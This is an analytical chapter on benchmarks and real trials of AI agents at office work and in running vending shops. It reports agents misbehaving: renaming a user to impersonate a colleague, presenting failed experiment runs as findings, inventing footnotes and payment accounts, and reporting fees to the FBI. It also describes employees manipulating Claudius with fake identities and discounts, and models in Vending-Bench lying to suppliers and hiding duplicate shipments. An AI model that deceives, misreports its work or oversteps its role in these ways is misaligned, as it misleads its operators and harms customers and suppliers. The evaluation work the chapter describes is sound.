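The agents in τ-bench deal with one customer and one written policy at a time, but most office work also depends on colleagues, shared files and records left by other people. Some benchmark builders add these to a test by inventing a whole company, which gives them more control over what the agent encounters. Others start from requests that a real company's employees have already made to an agent, which show what those employees needed.

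### TheAgentCompany: a simulated software firm

TheAgentCompany, which Xu and colleagues first published in 2024, is an invented software firm that runs on test servers. The servers host four open-source office programs: GitLab for code and documentation, ownCloud for files, Plane for project planning and RocketChat for messages. The builders filled these with projects, documents and user accounts. The agent can reach all four from its own computer, which has a browser and a command line.

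The agent's colleagues are also language models. Each has a name, a job and responsibilities, and some have information the agent needs. In one task, the agent has to move unfinished work items into the next planning period, notify the people responsible, run a program that measures how much of the code the tests cover, upload a report, and revise it after comments from a simulated project manager.

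Such a task can go partly right, so the graders award points at checkpoints along the way. The score is

S = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × F

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns four of five points scores 0.4, and one that earns all five scores 1. The formula gives some credit for partial work but treats finishing as worth much more.

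About 20 computer science students, software engineers and project managers spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months designing the 175 tasks, setting up their files, writing their graders and checking that everything worked. That is about 17 hours per task. But the setting revealed behaviour that a simpler test would have missed. In one run, an agent could not find the right colleague on RocketChat, so it renamed another user to match that colleague's name.

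A company of this kind still has no history of past operations. Hua and Lian (2026) point out in *WorkWorlds* that each task in TheAgentCompany creates or resets its own environment, and that the company consists of the systems and data the tasks need. Its employees do not each have their own view of the company. An agent has to work out which of two old documents still applies only if the task's writer put both in the environment.

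### A company built before its tasks

Hua and Lian therefore built the company before creating any tasks. Their test setup first fixes the version of the company's materials, the date, and the employee's "seat", meaning a job with its permissions. These settings determine every file the agent can see, including files unrelated to its task. In a small demonstration company, for example, a quality employee cannot see an approval record before the date it takes effect.

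The main company, PharmaCo, is based on historical data that a real pharmaceutical company donated. Hua and Lian removed identifying details and rewrote the materials so that no record matches a real product or person. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, with 72 grading criteria in total. Each expert also picked the files they thought an agent would need for each task, as most benchmark designers do.

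The agents did the same tasks with only the files an expert had selected, and again with everything the employee could see. The experts selected a median of nine files per task, while employees in two of the six seats could see 775. Grading and agent settings also stayed the same, so this isolates the effect of clutter, which the comparison of APEX-Agents with GDPval could not do.

| | Everything the employee could see | Files an expert picked |
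|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, all agents | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria met once the agent had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |
| Criteria met, Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Criteria met, Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| Criteria met, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% |

Picking the files in advance raised the pass rate by 8.7 percentage points. The estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points.

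The pass rate can be broken down to show where the difference comes from. If a is the share of criteria for which the agent read the evidence, p₁ its pass rate with the evidence and p₀ its pass rate without it, then

P(pass) = a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₀

With the full set of files, p₁ was 84.2% and p₀ was 23.2%. If the agents had found the evidence as often as they did in the experts' selections, their pass rate would have been 0.904 × 0.842 + 0.096 × 0.232, or about 78%. That is slightly above their actual rate with the selections, so the difference in finding evidence is enough to explain the whole gap in pass rates.

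The breakdown does not prove that extra files are harmless once an agent has found the evidence it needs. With hundreds of files to search, agents may have found mainly the evidence that was easy to locate, and the criteria that depend on that evidence may also be easier to meet. This could hide some of the harm from the extra files, and Hua and Lian treat the pass rates after agents found the evidence as only descriptive.

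The result also matters for choosing between models. Opus led Grok by 14.2 points with the full files but by only 7.7 with the experts' selections. The overall ranking stayed the same, as it did in the ImageNet studies, but a buyer who saw only the second result might reasonably choose Grok if it were cheaper, and would lose much of Opus's advantage in finding relevant material. In three of the eight tasks, the best agent differed between the two conditions, though each of these comparisons rests on little data.

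Simplifying a task doesn't always make it easier. In one of the eight, "validation defense", agents found the evidence equally often under both conditions, but the share of criteria they met was 13 points lower with the experts' files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that an agent needs to understand the evidence.

### How much depends on the expert

The two experts' selections raised the average pass rate by similar amounts, 9.1 and 8.2 points. But on individual tasks, switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. Hua and Lian take this as evidence that a benchmark's score depends on who assembled its materials.

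Some of the 6.6-point difference must be due to chance. The experts chose the same files in three of the eight tasks, yet the agents' results differed by at least 1.2 points in every task. Each agent attempted each task only twice with each selection, so chance could easily produce differences of several points. More runs with the same selections would show how much the experts' choices affect the results.

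UNDERWRITE, a benchmark for insurance underwriting, uses experts at an earlier stage than GDPval's final reviews, to help design the environment in which the agent works. They can add exceptions that outsiders would not think of, but this also gives a few people's experience more weight. An underwriter of commercial property may design quite a different environment from one who has spent ten years on car insurance.

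Involving more experts is expensive. The eight tasks in WorkWorlds cost about $18,000, or $2,250 each, excluding pilot tests and error correction. Most of the money paid for about 110 hours of the experts' time, because pharmaceutical documents take a long time to read. The budget allowed for only one company. Nobody in that company changed a file while the agent worked, so the experiment tests how well the agent searches records, but not how well it keeps up with changes to them.

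### Departments with separate permissions

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on who may do what. Its benchmark, EntCollabBench, divides a company among 11 agents in six departments. An agent in customer service cannot open the human resources system, so if a task requires a change there, it has to ask the agent responsible and pass on the information needed. Each agent has its own login, and the servers reject calls from an agent without the right one. Of the six organisational dimensions, this adds authority, interdependence and information that colleagues hold.

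Of the 300 tasks, 200 involve changing records, for example by reporting a computer fault or updating a personnel case. In the other 100, specialists in finance, law and procurement must decide whether a request complies with the rules. Yu and colleagues used language models to extract 290 rules for these tasks from the public handbook of the software company GitLab and from the European Union's data protection regulation. A program then builds a request that triggers certain rules and computes the correct decision.

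The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of all tasks. In multi-stage workflow tasks, it passed 78% of the stages but completed only 50% of the tasks. Strong models often carried out more than 80% of the individual roles correctly and still failed the task, because an agent did not involve another department or asked it to publish an article without attaching the text. Many workflows failed near the end, at a routine step such as an email or a calendar entry.

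These results are good evidence that the models of spring 2026 had trouble passing work to one another. They don't show how much the separate permissions lowered the scores, because Yu and colleagues did not run the same tasks with one agent that could use every system. τ²-bench made that sort of comparison when it gave the agent direct control of the customer's phone. The coworkers in EntCollabBench are all language models, so an unclear request may fail where a human would have asked what it meant.

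### Planted irregularities and accumulated ones

Test builders can also plant errors in their invented records. The Era by Eon benchmark uses a program to generate a company from a few settings, and injects dirty data, meaning records that are wrong, incomplete or inconsistent. EntCollabBench removes a fact that a rule requires, leaves out a supporting document, or adds rules that look relevant but do not apply. An agent fails if it approves a purchase without noticing that the quotation is missing.

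Yu and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out "human preferences, informal communication norms, and noisy or incomplete real-world records". They had made some of its records incomplete themselves, but a fact that a program deletes differs in several ways from one that goes missing in the course of business.

Items missing from real records often have a common cause. An insurer's claims might lack a policy start date in 10% of cases and a previous insurer's reference in 10%. If a program deleted each item independently, both would be missing in only 1% of claims (0.1 × 0.1), so an agent could usually recover one from the other. If all the incomplete claims came from a firm that the insurer took over, both would be missing in 10% of claims. Each item is missing equally often in the two cases, but in the second, ten times as many claims have neither item from which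 to recover the other.

A designer who creates an error by removing or altering information knows the right answer. In a real office, the staff may not know which of two addresses is correct, and the best response might be to phone the customer. Sometimes an apparent error is correct. For example, a discount that violates the written policy may follow an agreement that a sales director made years ago and that everyone in the department remembers. An agent trained on planted errors would learn to report the discount as a mistake.

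Planted errors are not always easier than real ones. Designers need enough errors to measure performance, so they may put one in half of the cases when an actual office has one in 20. A low score could then make a model look worse than it would be at work. Since some differences between the test and real work can raise scores and others can lower them, a tester cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed number of points.

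Agents can create this kind of disorder themselves. When asked to update a record, several models in EntCollabBench searched for it using the wrong field, failed to find it and created a duplicate. At a real company the duplicate would remain, and another employee might later update the wrong copy. EntCollabBench deletes its databases after each task, so the duplicate can't affect later tasks. A test that kept the same database for a hundred tasks would show whether an agent's mistakes make its later work harder.

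PharmaCo's irregularities are more likely to be realistic, because its events come from an actual company. But a program generates the files from structured data, and the rewriting that protected the donor may have removed some of the contradictions. A company that wanted to check how realistic its planted errors are could count the missing and conflicting entries in its own records, and how often they occur together, then reproduce those patterns in an invented copy. If agents did equally well on the real records and the copy, the company could use the copy with more confidence.

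### EnterpriseClawBench: 852 tasks from one startup

Test designers who start from real requests don't have to imagine what employees want. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the archive of an AI startup with more than 100 employees, who worked with an agent from March to May 2026. The employees made requests in private or group chats, uploaded files and received finished documents. Product managers and engineers made most of the requests, with fewer from finance, marketing, sales and personnel.

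Zhong and colleagues split the conversations into 5,291 possible tasks. They filtered these by length, looked for the original attachments, restored or replaced redacted confidential details, and checked whether a task depended on an outside network. They then judged whether each remaining request could stand on its own and rewrote it as a single prompt. A final trial confirmed that an agent could receive the files and return its output for grading. After these steps, 852 tasks (16%) remained.

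The employees' needs were real, but this process removed much of the setting. A manager might ask for "the same table as last week", see the result and explain that the northern office belongs in it too. The benchmark either excludes this exchange because it depends on earlier work, or turns it into one clear request that includes the northern office. The rewritten request gives the agent information that the manager supplied only after seeing the first attempt. Every task also starts in a fresh environment, whereas the employees' agent had a workspace that kept its files. The benchmark resembles GDPval in this respect, although it began with messier material.

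Zhong and colleagues manually checked a subset of 120 tasks and used it to compare 32 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and instructions. The highest score was 0.663, for GPT-5.5 in Codex. This is an average quality rating, not the share of tasks completed, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the outputs were usable.

The harness could matter more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three of the harnesses but 0.458 in a fourth, Hermes. Hermes more often blocked the model's actions until they were approved, or cut off the record of its work before the model had written the requested file. A company that saw only the lower score might reject Sonnet when the problem was the software around it. But if the company had good reasons to require approvals, 0.458 would be the more relevant result.

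The grading is weakest for slides, spreadsheets and other visual work. People rated 48 outputs that Sonnet 4.6 had also graded. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.79 for text, meaning they put the outputs in a fairly similar order, and −0.26 for visual work. The visual figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 outputs, but it gives no reason to trust the automatic ranking of a company's presentations, even when the requests are real.

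### The price of using real records

Zhong and colleagues published their method but not the tasks, because the startup's data contain internal business information. As with FrontierCode, secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data but also prevents outside audits. Another company can repeat the procedure with its own archive, but it cannot check whether the 0.663 figure is right.

The startup is also a single employer in the AI industry, and its staff probably know more than most people about how to write a request for an agent. Agents did worse on its marketing and finance tasks, which Zhong and colleagues attribute partly to the company's own scenarios and conventions. A hospital or a building firm has different conventions, and the scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle them.

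AlphaEval also draws its tasks from production, specifically from work that businesses already use agents for. Both benchmarks therefore contain only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, a limit that better data cleaning cannot remove. An employee who has seen an agent ruin two contracts is unlikely to upload another. The benchmarks also leave out work that people settle in a meeting or consider too sensitive to give to an agent.

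This selection can make a large difference. Suppose staff pass a quarter of their work to agents, which succeed at 80% of it but would succeed at only 30% of the rest. A perfect sample of the archive would give a score of 80%, while the success rate over all the work would be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3, or about 43%. Selection probably hid some of the benefit of AI in METR's second trial, whereas here it would make the agents look better. The archive is the right sample for a company that wants to replace one agent with another for the same requests, but a poor guide to how many jobs the agent could take over.

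### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI avoided this selection by basing its tasks on its employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

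In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI judged the models' work by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% on the rubric would mean that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

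An average of 65% does not mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues note that models may be meeting the easier criteria. They could suggest promising directions for research, for instance, but had more trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. Meeting most of the criteria is also much easier than meeting all of them. If a task has n criteria and a model meets each with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of a fully acceptable result is

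P(all met) = qⁿ

If a result must meet 20 independent criteria to be acceptable, a model that meets each one 95% of the time would produce an acceptable result in 36% of attempts. At 99%, this rises to 82%. Real criteria are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a request will fail several at once, but the example shows why a small rise in a rubric score can greatly increase how much work an employer can hand over. It also shows that a score can rise for a long time before the employer notices any benefit.

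A rubric score can hide a mistake like the one GPT-6 Astra made when it had to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A grader who checked only whether the conclusion matched the data might have accepted this finding, because the numbers were real and the experiment had run from start to finish. Someone who knew how such experiments go wrong would have looked at the empty answers first.

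An error of this kind is also worse than an unfinished task. A missing chart is obvious and somebody can make one, but a false finding may go into a report and influence the next experiment before anyone checks how the first was set up. A rubric's point total does not reflect this difference unless the rubric gives such errors enough weight, as FrontierCode does with its blockers.

### The task that left the test

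Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one on its first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. It is rare for the same organisation to test a task, set the standard for accepting the result and then change how its employees work. That change is stronger evidence about basic charts at Epoch AI than any score, but some first attempts are still not acceptable, which implies that somebody has to check them.

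Removing solved tasks keeps a test focused on what models cannot yet do, but it makes the average harder to interpret. If the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth task, scored at 100%, the leaders' average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. The difference would grow with each task removed. After a few years, a model could do most of the original work and still score 65% on what remained. To track the progress of automation, readers therefore need a list of the retired tasks and some idea of how much working time they used to take.

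The later round that Hong describes, which Epoch AI's *Publications* dates to 17 November 2026, included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two models had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, but like the rest they produced work that Epoch AI would not accept as it stood.

### Staff who grade their own substitutes

Tests on an organisation's own work usually need its employees as judges, because they know what a good result looks like. In February 2026, for example, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three tasks that came up at work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and judged the output by whether it was good enough to use.

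The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 settings. Claude Code produced a working site, but its forecasts differed greatly from the original's. Someone who had not worked with the model might have been impressed by the graphs and missed the difference. In the third task, ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of an article into the newsletter service Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor rested on the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could have stepped in, but an ordinary benchmark would not have required this supervision.

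The second task, writing an article, was harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.5 received all the data and then about forty comments over two rounds, but Ho still found so many small faults that starting again seemed easier. Some were factual errors, while others were matters of style or explanations that Ho disliked. Readers of the newsletter might not have minded all of them. An employee who has written such articles for years can easily mistake a personal habit for a requirement of the job.

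Employees also know that they are judging a possible replacement, which may make them stricter. They could equally be more lenient at an organisation that studies AI progress and whose staff enjoy using the newest models. Their judgement still has value either way. Another person could check Ho's most serious objections, such as the wrong forecasts and the invented footnotes.

The standard of "rejected or revised" has a related weakness, because people's work is revised too. Ho mentions usually getting many helpful comments from colleagues on a draft. If Epoch AI would also send back most of its employees' first drafts, failing on the first attempt does not distinguish the models from people, and the number of corrections would be more informative. The October test allowed only one attempt, so it could not measure how quickly a model improves with feedback. In February, two rounds of comments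 had fixed some problems and introduced new ones, but that was one article and a much older model.

Epoch AI could account for strict judges as METR did, by including human work. Employees would complete the same tasks, and colleagues would grade all the results without being told who produced them. For a graphic or a short report, this would probably take a few working days per task. Graders would sometimes recognise the model's style, but the comparison would show how often a competent colleague meets the full standard at the first attempt.

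## Vending-Bench and Project Vend: one business, simulated and real

Epoch AI's models did one task at a time, and each task ended when they handed in a result. A shopkeeper's decisions have longer effects, since a bad order in March leaves less money for stock in April. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, published a simulation of this kind of work in February 2025, and within weeks an agent was also running a real shop. The agents in the simulation and the shop had much the same job, which makes it easier to see what the simulation left out.

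### A vending machine with a demand formula

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a 12-slot vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent looked for products and wholesalers on the web and ordered by email. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using information about the real firms from a search engine. The goods arrived in a simulated storeroom a few days later. On the first agent's instructions, a second agent, standing in for a human worker, filled the machine, set prices and collected cash.

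The simulation had no individual customers, only a formula for demand. For each product, GPT-4o chose a reference price r, the usual sales b at that price, and an elasticity e, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. In its simplest form, the expected number of sales per day at price p is

q = b × (1 + e × (p − r) / r) × k

where k combines the effects of the weekday, month, weather and variety of products. The simulator then adds some random noise and limits sales to the available stock. For a drink with usual sales of 10, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price to $2.40 cuts expected sales to 7 when k is 1.

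The score was the agent's net worth at the end of the run, counting its cash, the cash still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. The human baseline was one person who played for five hours and finished with $844. Although o3-mini finished with more than the person, it made money more slowly. It gained $407 over an average of 86 simulated days before its sales stopped, or $4.73 a day, while the person gained $344 over 67 days, or $5.13 a day. Sonnet did much better than either, but one person's result can't show how a typical human would have done.

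Individual runs also varied widely around the averages. Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it ended with $476, the starting money less $24 in fees. GPT-4o averaged 258 items sold per run and a final net worth of $335, so an agent that gave up early could outscore one that kept trading at a loss. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer test with several vending sites, makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

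In the logs, many failures began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent ordered restocking on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In the shortest Sonnet run, the agent instead declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice. Backlund and Petersson examined whether the agents broke down because their working memory had filled up, but the day it filled was only weakly correlated with the day sales stopped (0.17).

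### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a fridge, a few baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the goods, set the prices and talked on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the supply side was still partly staged.

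One customer asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. Employees persuaded it to issue discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a cube. When an employee asked why it offered staff 25% off although 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. On a drink that costs $2 wholesale and sells for $2.50, a 25% discount changes a 50-cent profit into a 12.5-cent loss.

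Claudius made some mistakes without any persuasion from customers. For a time, it told them to send money to a payment account it had invented. It did not take up an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which it could have bought online for $15. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. The formula in Vending-Bench does not account for free alternatives nearby.

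The shop was worth less at the end of the month than at the start. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. In the simulation, an older Claude model had more than quadrupled its money on average, so someone who had seen only that result would have expected the shop to make a profit. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and tools differed, but the shop used the newer model.

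Results elsewhere were no better. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay for it out of that credit. Andon Labs counts this as a $49,000 loss, though mostly on paper, because the agent later cancelled orders from the promotion. People also copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person had to approve the purchase.

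### What the simulation predicted and what it missed

Vending-Bench did show one kind of failure that later occurred in the real business, in which an agent treats a small problem as a catastrophe. At one of the real sites, Andon Labs employees were slow to process some refunds. After about half an hour without an answer, an agent acting as chief executive was writing notes in capital letters about a "nuclear" payment crisis. Agents in the simulation had done something similar when a delivery came a few hours later than they expected.

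Claudius also lost track of its situation at the end of March 2025. It invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal on 1 April after inventing an explanation involving an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but the long, strange Vending-Bench logs had made it less surprising.

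Vending-Bench did not reveal the problem with discounts, because nobody in the simulation could ask for a discount. The simulated customers in τ-bench can talk, although they are too cooperative.

| | Vending-Bench (2025) | Office shop | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | A demand formula | Employees who chat, bargain and play tricks | A demand model, plus complaints and refund demands |
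| Requests | None | Anything from Dutch chocolate milk to tungsten cubes | Refunds |
| Suppliers | Simulated, based on real firms | Andon Labs as wholesaler in the first phase | Simulated; some overcharge or cheat |
| Colleagues | A second agent that follows instructions | Andon Labs employees, later other agents | None |
| Restocking | A command to the second agent | People, at an hourly rate | A software tool |

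Some of these omissions made the simulated job harder. A simulation without people leaves out those who help the agent as well as those who exploit it. An agent in Vending-Bench had no colleague to tell it that the delivery would come in the afternoon, whereas people in the offices often corrected the agents. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking whether its plan was feasible helped keep it on track, and well-meaning customers did this too.

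### The second phase

Anthropic had argued that better tools and instructions could fix many of Claudius's mistakes. *Project Vend* (2025), its report on the second phase, describes the attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the old model. Claudius received a customer database, a web browser, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. New instructions told it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

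The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes. These checks address the first phase's most basic error, quoting a price before finding out the cost.

Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive. A separate agent for T-shirts and other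 merchandise was more useful, partly because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

The model, tools, instructions and locations all changed within a few months, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed. Anthropic says employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. If, for example, they had requested 200 discounts in one month and 40 in a later one, and Claudius had agreed to half each time, discounts would have fallen from 100 to 20, or by 80%, even though Claudius was as easy to persuade as before. Anthropic reports the fall in discounts but not the number of requests.

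Other tricks still worked. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about the result of a vote and announced that an employee called Mihir was now chief executive.

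The new tools offered little protection here. An inventory that shows the cost of a cube prevents a sale below cost, because people know in advance which number to check. Nobody had anticipated onion contracts, so no tool checked for them. To handle such requests well, an agent has to notice by itself that something is odd, or ask a person who would.

Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try to mislead the agents in the newspaper's newsroom. According to the news site Futurism, the shop started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism contrasts this with the much better results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in simulation. The simulation contained nobody like the reporters, so those results do not show that Opus 4.6 would have resisted them.

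### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs used what it had learned from the real machines to revise the simulation, releasing the new version as *Vending-Bench 2*. In it, suppliers may quote absurd prices or offer one product and try to deliver another, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Dissatisfied customers may demand refunds at any time. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders and runs the business for a simulated year. Its score is the money in its account at the end, so unsold stock does not count.

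The additions in Vending-Bench 2 make suppliers much more difficult to deal with, but the costliest mistakes in the office reports involved customers. Refund demands put some customer pressure on the agent, but they do not test whether it gives a discount to a friendly employee, accepts a false identity or sells something it has never priced. A good result in Vending-Bench 2 is therefore better evidence about how an agent handles purchasing than about how it handles customers.

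In scores published on 24 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Astra's lead of $1,087 is about as large as the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for its score. The balances also leave out the price of running the models, which for a simulated year is $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead to $381, which a buyer could reasonably ignore.

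Newer and generally stronger models do not always score higher. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a leader on Epoch AI's general index, came 12th in November. The model recognised the test, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly.

Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, around four times Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated this figure without having a person play the game, and it shows only how much room the simulation leaves for improvement. The simulated dollar amounts also don't predict what a real machine would earn, because they depend on how many customers the simulator generates. Astra's average balance from one simulated machine is more than the roughly $14,000 in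 total sales that Andon Labs reported in August 2025 for all seven real machines.

### Agents that drive too hard a bargain

In the offices, agents lost money by trying too hard to please, but some newer models in the simulation have the opposite fault. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning showed that it had invented the number deliberately. Opus 5.5, for example, paid $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds and made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments it received.

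The instructions encourage this behaviour to some extent, since they tell the agent that only its bank balance counts. A real supplier might ask for an invoice or stop dealing with the shop, and a customer who was refused a refund might complain to the building manager. An employer would want to know about such behaviour even if it made money, but the bank balance doesn't distinguish a successful lie from a good purchase. A high score doesn't require lying, however, because Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra doing it.

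The contrast with Project Vend does not prove that the newer models would be tougher with office workers. An agent may be ruthless with a distant wholesaler and still give a discount to someone who asks politely on Slack. Andon Labs could test this by running the newest models in an office or by adding bargaining customers to the simulation.

### Turning operating records into tests

Andon Labs could base such customers on the messages its real customers have sent. A tester could give each new model the same stock list, cash balance and opening request, such as one for a $1 Tesla, an onion contract or a free bag of crisps. The later messages are less useful because each was a reply to what the old agent had written. Once a new agent answers differently, a person or a simulated user has to continue the conversation.

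Running the original Claudius, with Sonnet 3.7 and its old tools, in the revised simulation would also help. If it lost money through the same mistakes as in the office, the simulation would have reproduced something important about the real shop. A healthy profit would mean that the simulation still lacked whatever had caused the losses. The second-phase version would provide another check, since in an accurate simulation it should outperform the original by roughly as much as it did with real customers.

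Past failures are an incomplete guide to future ones. An agent could learn to refuse every onion contract and still accept a similar illegal agreement about another product. Testers therefore need to vary the details and set aside some real incidents that they don't use to design the simulation.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, which should produce records of other kinds of problems. Its website lists a market and a café among its real-world projects. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, names two agents in physical retail, Luna and Mona. It reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor for Mona, which apparently runs the café, but this figure does not show whether the business makes a profit. Mona has also made deals with other businesses and hosted events, one of them at a loss in return for publicity. Vending-Bench 2 does not test that kind of decision, because it simulates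 a single vending machine and scores the model in cash.

### Unusual customers and interested parties

Most of the customers in these trials worked in AI and enjoyed testing the agents. Andon Labs recorded several attempts to trick the agents on a typical day at every site, and accepts that this may have made the trials less realistic. An ordinary office would probably have fewer people who try to buy a laptop for $5. It might also have fewer who recognise a dangerous mistake and warn the agent, as the employee did with the onion contract. The real losses could therefore overstate or understate what other workplaces would lose, and there were too few sites to tell which.

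Anthropic could have learned more about its improvements by introducing them at random. It had machines in three cities, so each week it could have randomly chosen which ones used the new checklist, while keeping the model and the other tools the same. Customers who remembered last week's discount would have made the result somewhat less clear, but Anthropic could still have separated the effect of the checklist from that of a better model or customers losing interest. Such an experiment would have been less suited to the project's other purpose of finding problems nobody had thought of.

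Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic sells Claude, and Andon Labs earns its money evaluating and deploying agents. The two are close partners. Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Andon Labs' founders, notes that Andon was the only outside evaluator with its own section in the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published failures that made its product look foolish, which is a reason to believe they happened. Its claim that the second phase fixed much of the problem deserves more caution, because a seller would hope for that result and no outside group has repeated the trial.

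## Medical chatbots: physicians' benchmarks, trials with the public and clinics

The evidence from medicine covers more stages of testing than the evidence from the office shops. Researchers have tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a benchmark written by physicians, in trials with members of the public, and in working clinics in Nairobi. GPT-4o is now an old model, but these tests show how much results can differ between settings even when the model stays roughly the same.

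### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 medical conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the reply.

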